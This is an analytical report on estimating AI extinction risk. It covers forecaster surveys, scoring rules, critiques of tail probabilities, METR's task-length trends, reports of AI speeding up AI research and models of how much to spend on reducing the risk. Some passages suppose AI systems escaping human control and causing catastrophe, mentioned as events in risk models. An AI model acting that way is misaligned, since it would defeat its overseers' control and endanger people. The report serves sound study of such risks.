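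FRI tested a different format on the public. In an ordinary survey, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up, members of the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including one in two for a coin toss, one in 300,000 for death by lightning and one in ten million for a newborn becoming US president. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause.

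This change would reverse Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with bednets at their most cautious count of future lives, 10¹⁴. They assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. If the risk is 2%, $100 saves 2,000 lives. If it is one in 30 million, $100 saves 0.003 lives, fewer than the 0.025 saved by spending it on bednets.

Neither number is a very reliable measure of what people believe. The percentage format pulls answers up towards whole numbers, and a list of examples that includes lightning and presidents may pull them down. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A better test would use the same examples in both formats, then repeat the comparison with more common events, such as the roll of a die.

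Superforecasters are used to small probabilities, and many experts had settled views before the tournament, so a new format would probably affect them much less than it affected the public, but the effect could still matter a great deal. If it lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of 1,000, far less than the public's drop, the result would be about one in 33,000.

Even ordinary surveys of specialists are open to interpretation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that experts give substantially different answers when the same question is framed differently. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. As with Froolow's survey, the choice of average changes the expected loss about threefold. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)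 reports that a Harvard audience, asked an adapted version of that question, gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% range. The audience chose to attend an event about the risk, which may explain much of the difference. But they also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question added the condition that AI development went unimpeded.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check in time

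A forecaster can't collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the worry that this tempts people to give low probabilities, and describes how the tournament's organisers tried to prevent this by paying for other things, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of intermediate events.

For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Each person gave a forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted the others most closely earned the best scores. The idea is that if everyone studies a question seriously, their answers should move towards the truth, so a person trying to predict those answers has a reason to study it too. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary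 scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues for combining new methods for long-term debates with the usual checks on short-term accuracy.

Forecasters who scored better gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. An analyst who relied on these scores would cut the experts' figure by a factor of 12.

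It would be rash to judge forecasters' small probabilities by how well they predict other people's forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts was five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. People who worried a lot about AI tended to overestimate how much others worried, which lowered their scores whether or not they were right about the danger.

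Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers also fails when the group shares a mistake. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and almost everyone believes it is 1%. Someone who works out the right answer and expects the others to have done the same will predict 0.1%, and will score worse than someone who writes 1% without much thought. Since FRI has published the 2022 medians, participants in a later tournament could also score well by copying them.

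### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. Insurers use records of similar events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers combine counts of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgment, which a sceptic might accept from someone with a good enough track record.

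Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. In their example, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

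They consider two scores. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They find that detecting a habit of overestimating tail risks would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score, and conclude that such a habit is "empirically undetectable".

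### Checking the calculation

The number of questions needed is roughly

N = 1.645² × variance of the score difference ÷ (average score difference)²

because 95% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. Let ε be G's minimum forecast, here 0.01. F and G give different forecasts only when the true probability is below ε. Averaged over all questions, F's lead is about ε²/4 under the log score and ε³/3 under the Brier score.

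Narayanan and Kapoor kept the powers of ε and dropped constants such as the 4 and the 3. They also used a variance of 0.1 for both scores, but the correct values are 0.25 and 0.039. With the constants restored, their setup needs about 2 billion forecasts under the log score and 2 trillion under the Brier score, so their conclusion looks even stronger.

But their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. Nearly all the noise then comes from luck, since one forecaster may get more surprising events than the other. Tournaments normally give everyone the same questions. When F and G answer the same ones, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is 1% or more, and that noise cancels. The variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to about ε²/4 under the log score, and from 0.078 to about ε⁴/3 under the Brier score. The table shows the effect, using this reference's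 own calculations.

| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F leads | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| F and G answer the same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

In the middle row, about 1,100 of the 110,000 questions have a true probability below 1%, with an average of 0.5%. G gives each of these a 1% chance, which implies that about 11 will happen, while F's probabilities imply five or six. The bell-curve approximation is rough with so few events. An exact calculation for the log score gives about 140,000 questions, including about 1,400 with a true probability below 1%.

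The cancellation depends on F and G agreeing about everything else, which real forecasters don't do. If each also makes independent errors of about five percentage points on ordinary questions, detecting F's advantage on rare events from the Brier score takes about 80 billion shared questions. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an overall score hides exaggerated tail risks. Scoring rare events separately solves this problem and takes only about a thousand questions.

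Telling 3% from 0.38% would take fewer questions. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to each of 100 unrelated events and another gives 0.38%. If 0.38% is right, the forecaster who gave it has a 94% chance of the better log score. If 3% is right, the forecaster who gave 3% has about an 80% chance. Much smaller probabilities still can't be tested this way in practice. If a forecaster says one in 100,000 and the true probability is even lower, about 300,000 questions have to pass without an event before the record is clear evidence against the forecast. The superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030 was one in a million.

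Unlike people, AI systems wouldn't tire of answering thousands of questions about unlikely events. The best of them probably match superforecasters on one standard test, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The harder problem is finding suitable questions. They have to resolve within a few years, and they can't all depend on the same thing, as a hundred questions about next year's AI models would. Most importantly, someone who is well calibrated about dam failures and coups may still be badly wrong about AI. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the lack of similar events. It is a better argument than the one about a trillion forecasts, and collecting more forecasts would not answer it.

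### Whether scoring rules inflate the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, so both think that someone with a wide range of probabilities in mind will rationally report the high end.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The forecaster gets the best expected log score by reporting the mean of the two, 0.50005%. That is the right number for calculating an expected loss, but it would mislead a reader who took it as the forecaster's typical guess.

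Narayanan and Kapoor's other reasons for suspecting that forecasters overestimate the risk are stronger. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons to expect estimates to be too low, but they set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom.

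### Decisions without a stated probability

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it would probably increase the risk, as they also claim. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high.

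Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, disagree with Nassim Taleb and others who want strong precautions against systemic risks without relying on forecasts. They argue that anyone can invent a worst-case story about any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. Deciding which stories to act on therefore requires judging how likely they are, even if nobody writes that judgment down.

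The same applies to a decision not to act. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values the loss at $100 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as though the chance is lower, or as though the rule wouldn't work. Both 2022 medians for extinction are above 0.1%, and the public's figure of one in 30 million is far below it.

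This doesn't make the available forecasts any better. Tetlock and colleagues concede there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of forecasting skill to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. The tournaments that made superforecasters' reputation used questions about events that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely. The reply also doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, whose objection is partly about legitimacy. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a government could accept that principle even if it privately thought the risk was 3%.

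Better forecasts help people decide when to sound an alarm. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, to catch half of all real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of cases where there is no threat, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99%, superforecasters have to accept false alarms in 90% of those cases, and ordinary forecasters in 96%. Skill therefore helps least when missing a threat would be so terrible that people will tolerate almost any number of false alarms.

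Another reader of the essay pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecast doesn't show how much a precaution is worth. If astronomers were sure to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop looking for them. A forecast of 0.38% for AI likewise reflects whatever precautions the forecaster expects. To value a precaution, an analyst needs two probabilities, one with it and one without it, and the main tournament questions covered neither.

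### Writing the scenario before estimating its probability

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that forecasters need a decent list of the catastrophes AI could cause before they're asked for a probability of catastrophe, and that nobody has one. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

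The idea comes from terrorism insurance in the United States. A federal programme asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium through central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. The request specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which of its policies cover buildings and workers under the radioactive cloud.

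In the proposed version, an agency writes a scenario, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent and releasing it on a subway. Underwriters estimate its probability over a set period and the losses if it happens, and they update their estimates in response to real events. The agency combines these estimates into a revised figure for that kind of risk, publishes it with the scenario, and starts again with a new one. Over time, the underwriters put a price on events that nobody had previously imagined. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, and expect the process to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency.

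A small example shows what the output could look like. The probabilities and losses are invented.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disrupts a regional power grid | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| AI helps someone cause a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | $2 trillion | $200 million |
| AI causes the collapse of civilisation | 1 in 1 million | $500 trillion | $500 million |

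The collapse accounts for two-thirds of the $750 million total. A reader can see which scenario the estimate depends on and challenge it, which they couldn't do if given only the 3%. But the one-in-a-million probability is still somebody's judgment, and if the right figure is one in 100,000, the total rises to $5.25 billion.

The Atlanta exercise is also a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities, because insurers in it estimate only what the bomb would cost. Adding detail to a scenario makes the loss easier to estimate but the scenario less likely. An attack on one street corner on one Tuesday is far less probable than an attack on some city in some year, yet the detailed version often feels more believable. Underwriters would have to estimate the chance of all similar events together, counting an event only once when it fits two scenarios.

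The mathematical model treats catastrophes as random jumps in losses and assumes that the average jump is finite. That assumption is safe for a damaged power grid. For extinction, it excludes the problem Weitzman raised, that the expected loss may be infinite, and underwriters would have to decide how much of the future to count before they could price the risk.

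## Testing whether changing trends make tail estimates unreliable

Past losses help an underwriter estimate risk only while the causes of loss stay the same. A long-range AI estimate depends on its rates holding for thousands or millions of years, or changing as the model assumes, but the measured pace of AI progress has not held steady for even two years.

### Three kinds of change

An analyst can sometimes describe a change in advance. For example, a time of perils model specifies when extinction risk falls and by how much, so the analyst can test those assumptions by trying other dates and other sizes of fall.

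An unknown but constant rate can look like a falling one. Suppose a company buys 1,000 laptops. Half come from a bad batch with a 20% chance of failing each month, and half from a good batch with a 1% chance. In the first month, 10.5% fail. A year later, the monthly failure rate among the survivors is 2.4%, because most of the bad laptops have already failed, not because any laptop has become more reliable. The gamma-distributed hazard rate behaves the same way. The company can discover the cause by checking each laptop's batch number, but humanity has only one history, and long survival is consistent with either a rate that was always low or one that started high and fell.

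Other changes are missing from every model. A town with a century of rainfall records can still be unprepared for a flood caused by a dam failing upstream. An analyst can reserve some probability for "something else", but has to invent both that probability and the value of that outcome.

### Trends that agree for two years

Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every seven months. Three doublings take 21 months and ten take 70. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The first n doublings then take

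7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 70 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The first three doublings take 19 months and the first ten take 46. Any number of doublings takes less than 70 months in total, so the trend grows without limit as it approaches month 70 and has no finite value from then on.

The table shows each trend's level as a multiple of its starting value. It also includes a slowing trend, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

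| Trend | Month 21 | Month 35 | Month 60 | Month 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 6.7 | 19 | 90 | 150 |
| Steady | 8 | 32 | 380 | 930 |
| Accelerating | 10 | 96 | 360,000 | 1.4 trillion |

At month 21 the accelerating trend is only 31% above the steady one, a gap that ordinary measurement error can hide. An analyst might therefore give the accelerating trend a 1% probability and the steady trend 99%. The accelerating trend would then account for 1.3% of the expected level at month 21 and 91% at month 60. From month 70 the expected level is infinite.

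No real quantity follows such a formula all the way. The accelerating trend therefore has to bend before month 70, but the first 21 months of data don't show when.

### METR's extrapolation of task length

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran leading models released from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, released by OpenAI in April 2025. Over the whole period, it doubled about every 207 days.

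They extrapolated this line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. To see how far noise could move the date, they perturbed the data at random 10,000 times for each source of noise. Some perturbations resampled the tasks, the runs or the models. Others changed the statistical settings or multiplied the human times by random factors. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. (The paper ends the interval in mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. The earlier date fits the stated width.)

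Two years is a narrow interval for a forecast of this kind because it excludes two things that Kwa and colleagues say account for most of their uncertainty: future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. The 10,000 perturbations show how well the data determine a straight line on a logarithmic plot, assuming the trend stays straight in the future.

The paper also warns that the trend might be changing. Models from 2024 and 2025 lay above the trend line, and extending their trend alone put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that extrapolation, which rested on seven models.

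### How the extrapolation fared

The faster trend has been more accurate so far. Extrapolated from o3, the horizon would reach about five hours by February 2026 with the 207-day doubling time, and about eight hours with the 143-day doubling time that the paper found for 2024 models. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released that month.

METR's interval for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper bound on its ability. He concludes that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. The old trend falls at the bottom of the interval.

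The long tasks had problems too. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. In May it added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The one-month threshold is ten times that long, so the suite could not confirm whether a model had passed it.

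In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Progress was slower on work that needs judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

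The mid-2029 forecast now looks late. A model with a 12-hour time horizon needs 3.8 more doublings to reach 167 hours. It would get there in spring 2028 at the old pace, just before the forecast's 80% interval begins, or in summer 2027 at the 2024 pace. If we start instead from the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, the old pace leads to 167 hours at the end of 2028.

The shape of the trend also depends on whether progress is measured by task length or by difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, leading models' horizons rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 in December 2024, mostly within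 the range where difficulty barely changes. Later increases have been in a range where difficulty rises faster, so a plot of difficulty would probably show more acceleration than METR's plot of time does.

Critics have a stronger point about real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI does inside companies. On his analysis, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR-based extrapolations predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the underlying data:

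| Estimated human time for a research task | Agents' success rate, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The horizon on real work is certainly shorter than METR's. In October, agents still failed at just over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. But they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on tasks half as long seven months earlier. At success rates of around a quarter to a third, the horizon on real work therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as the original trend. Naam found slower growth at a higher standard of reliability, so both findings can be right.

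### A possible break in October 2025

In 2026 Anthropic let four METR researchers study its internal data for 11 weeks. Their report of 5 November tracks a composite score from many tests. The main figures come from 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, this ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change in the trend, to 2.9.

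Shapes other than a faster slope alone can also fit the data. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.) In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well.

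The choice between these shapes matters far more in later years than in the first. A one-off jump of 10 points on top of the old pace adds 25 points in the first year, compared with 29 for the faster pace. After five years, the one-off jump and the old pace have added 85 points in total, compared with 145 for the faster pace.

Outsiders can do little to settle this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and quotes a sceptic who thought the report was missing too much. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the extra speed, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR accepts that readers have to rely on its judgment for this more than is ideal.

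### A forecast that gave the change under 4%

A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did badly even though it allowed for AI speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

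The team changed its forecasts at once. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029. A company with AI at roughly this level would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In November everyone who wrote the update expected AI to reach this level in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

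The update compares several ways of reaching a date.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

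The four methods' dates span about 16 months, which is a small range for this subject. But the methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less informative than agreement among four separate forecasts would be. The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulated histories that match the speed-up, which was very unlikely under the model. That date is particularly weak because it depends on the tail of the model's assumptions, where nobody had much reason to check them. Requiring the histories to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the date later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

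A single event that a model gave a 4% chance doesn't refute the model, since about one in 25 such events should happen. But it is evidence for any rival model that gave it a higher probability. If a rival had given the speed-up a 40% chance, the odds between the two models would shift tenfold in the rival's favour.

The group had already lost some confidence in task length as a guide. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They added that, as in the earlier comparison of steady and accelerating trends, disagreement over how sharply the trend bends upwards can produce vastly different dates.

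### Arrival dates and their record

Forecasters usually summarise arrival dates by the median, because any chance of "never" makes the average wait infinite. Leaving "never" out gives a finite average, but it can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI matches human experts in 2030, 40% in 2040 and 20% in 2100. The mean is 2048. New evidence then convinces the forecaster to move the 20% from 2100 to "never". The mean of the remaining dates is 2035, 13 years earlier, even though the forecaster has become more doubtful about AI. The median, which counts "never" as later than any date, is 2040 both times. The best summary is the median along with the probability of "never", or the whole curve of probability against date.

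Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes two large surveys of AI researchers, a year apart. Between them, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording the same definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year change in the first median.

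A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because they would already have made it. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests forecasters have been reacting too slowly. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier in their last two updates, slightly in August 2026 and sharply in November.

Such revisions are a good reason to shorten a forecast for 2028. They say very little about extinction risk in the year 3000.

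### Putting time into Carlsmith's model

Carlsmith's six premises give the probability that a series of things goes wrong, regardless of when other events happen. Froolow, whose survey supplied the 1.6% estimate, later rebuilt the model as a race in which the first of three events to happen decides the outcome. The events are a catastrophe from AI systems outside human control, a complete solution to alignment, which would reduce the risk of that catastrophe to zero, and an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian state.

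Froolow held the probability of each step at its survey average, drew the timings from respondents' answers, and simulated the race thousands of times. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, but about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. The race between the two dates includes their answers, whereas a comparison of medians would always put the solution slightly too late. Moving the date of AI's invention from 2024 to 2070 also roughly halves the risk.

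The result is only as good as the analyst's model of the change. Some of the missing 3.1 percentage points moved to other disasters, so the total risk to humanity fell by less than that. In the model, alignment also arrives in a single step and never fails afterwards. If careless developers could undo it, or if each year's more powerful systems were harder to control, adding time could raise the estimate.

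Even if we accept the correction, it reduces an expected loss by only a third, while a different assumption about the path of later extinction risk can change that loss by a factor of thousands.

### Whether past data can settle the tail

The main argument against tail estimates in a changing world is that past data don't determine future rates if rates can change. The tail depends on future rates, so its size comes from the analyst's prior assumptions.

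The argument is too strong for changes that have already begun, because data can distinguish an accelerating trend from a steady one once the curves separate. Suppose a new model appears every seven months and each measurement has an independent error of about half a doubling, or 40%. If the accelerating trend is the true one, the evidence will typically favour it over the steady trend by only 1.4 to 1 after 21 months. The ratio rises to about 6 to 1 after 28 months and about 850 to 1 after 35 months. An analyst who also has to estimate the starting level and the first doubling time will need longer, but can still eventually tell the trends apart.

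The argument is correct for a change that hasn't started. A steady trend that continues indefinitely and one that stops at month 100 lead to identical predictions for the first 100 months. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each, and that ratio is exactly 1 for every reading in this period. After 99 months of perfect measurements, the analyst's credence in the stop is therefore unchanged. The same holds for a fall in extinction risk in the year 3000.

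Evidence about causes can still help. A flood engineer can learn things by inspecting a dam that aren't in a century of rainfall records. Kwa and colleagues say that slower growth in computing power would slow their trend, while training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed it up. People can observe all of these changes before they affect task lengths. It is much harder to think of anything observable today that would help estimate the hazard rate of a civilisation 100,000 years old.

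### Change can make the tail larger or smaller

Leaving out the tail because the data can't settle it gives it a value of zero, which is also an assumption about future rates, and a very confident one. In a simple example, a civilisation has a hazard rate of 0.1% per year, and the rate changes after year 1,000. Each year of survival counts as 1.

| Hazard rate after year 1,000 | Expected duration (years) | Share from the longest-lasting 1% of outcomes | Share from after year 5,000 |
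|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Rises to 1% | 669 | 2.2% | Practically none |
| Falls to 0.001% | 37,400 | 12% | 94% |
| 1% credence in the fall, 99% in no change | 1,364 | 30% | 26% |

The tail matters less if the hazard rate rises and more if it falls. The longest-lasting 1% of outcomes contribute a larger share of the value when we give a fall a 1% chance than when we are certain of it. This is because a certain fall makes a long future fairly likely, which spreads the value across many outcomes, while an unlikely fall means that almost all the value comes from a few very long futures.

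Ignorance about the direction of change doesn't cancel out either. With a 1% credence in the rise and another 1% in the fall, the expected duration is 1,361 years, practically the same as with the fall alone. A higher hazard rate can remove at most the years after 1,000, which were worth 368 to begin with, while a lower one can add tens of thousands. To keep the fall's contribution below a tenth of the total, the analyst needs a credence under about one in 330. Somebody who claims to know nothing about later rates can hardly be that sure. (If the long future would be bad, the same asymmetry multiplies the harm.)

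Tarsney knows of no body of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody has measured accuracy over such periods. At shorter ranges, accuracy clearly declines with distance. In Tetlock's study of political experts, it fell towards chance within about five years but, as Tarsney stresses, remained significantly above it. Poor foresight is a reason to discount claims about the far future heavily, but the record doesn't justify ignoring them.

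That reply refutes the case for ignoring the tail, but it doesn't support any particular probability for the fall. An analyst who chooses 1% and one who chooses 0.01% can both fit every observation so far, even though their tails differ by a factor of 100.

### What an analyst can check

The easiest first test is to fit a steady, an accelerating and a slowing trend to the same data, give each a credence, and record what each predicts for next year before the results arrive. In METR's comparison, an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A logistic curve, which levels off, is harder to rule out. METR explains that its early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times the current level,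 the curve is only about 1% below the exponential today.

Forecasts over one or two years test a forecaster's probabilities as well as the trend curves. They should cover benchmark scores and the quantities that drive the long-range estimate, such as how much AI speeds up research. A forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction can correct for it, but the correction becomes less reliable the further a forecast extends beyond one or two years.

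Two lines with different slopes always fit the data at least slightly better than one, so a break test checks whether they fit much better. The analyst should also fit a jump with no change of slope, because the two can look similar at first, as they do in Anthropic's scores. If an analyst tries 20 break dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. The chance is lower when tests of neighbouring dates overlap, but picking the date by looking at the chart still exaggerates the evidence. New data from after the chosen date give a fairer test, though no break test can detect a break that hasn't happened yet.

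*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, and recommends monitoring that looks for discontinuities as well as extending trends. It also suggests agreeing in advance on which developments would require planners to change their assumptions. For example, planners who assume slow progress would have to revise that assumption if AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research.

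## Deciding what to do with an estimate that depends on the tail

When a large share of an estimate comes from the tail, the most informative next step is to repeat the analysis without the distant future. If the same option still ranks first, a funder can ignore most of the disagreement about later centuries. If a different option ranks first, the funder needs a rule for handling small chances of enormous value, and the available rules lead to different choices.

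### How much to spend if only living people count

In 2025 Jones built a model that makes this comparison for AI. In its main version, society cares only about people alive today. It faces a single risk that AI kills everyone, which strikes at the end of a period of T years, and it can spend a share s of GDP each year on reducing that risk to

δ(s) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

In the baseline, T is 10 years and δ₀, the risk without any spending, is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of this risk (φ = 0.5). Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part (ξ = 0.5), lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

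Jones values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in US safety regulation, or about 180 years of average consumption. The figure falls to about 122 years after a 1% yearly discount and an adjustment for the risk coming ten years from now, when people have fewer years left to lose. Spending should rise until the consumption lost by spending one more dollar is worth as much as the resulting gain in survival.

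The model's answer is 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
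| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk strikes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The risk strikes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The last row adds a future generation as large as today's population, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40.

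Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the starting risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing was best in the 33.1% of runs where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and cut the share of runs where spending nothing was best to 15%.

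### Ten years of spending at the price of one

These percentages are too high because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up 1.58 years of income. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth 0.41 years at 122 years of consumption per life. Even eliminating the full half of the risk that can be removed would be worth only 0.61 years.

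With both sides measured in years, spending is worthwhile only if

δ₀ × φ × ln(1/(1 − ξ)) × value of a life in years of consumption > 1

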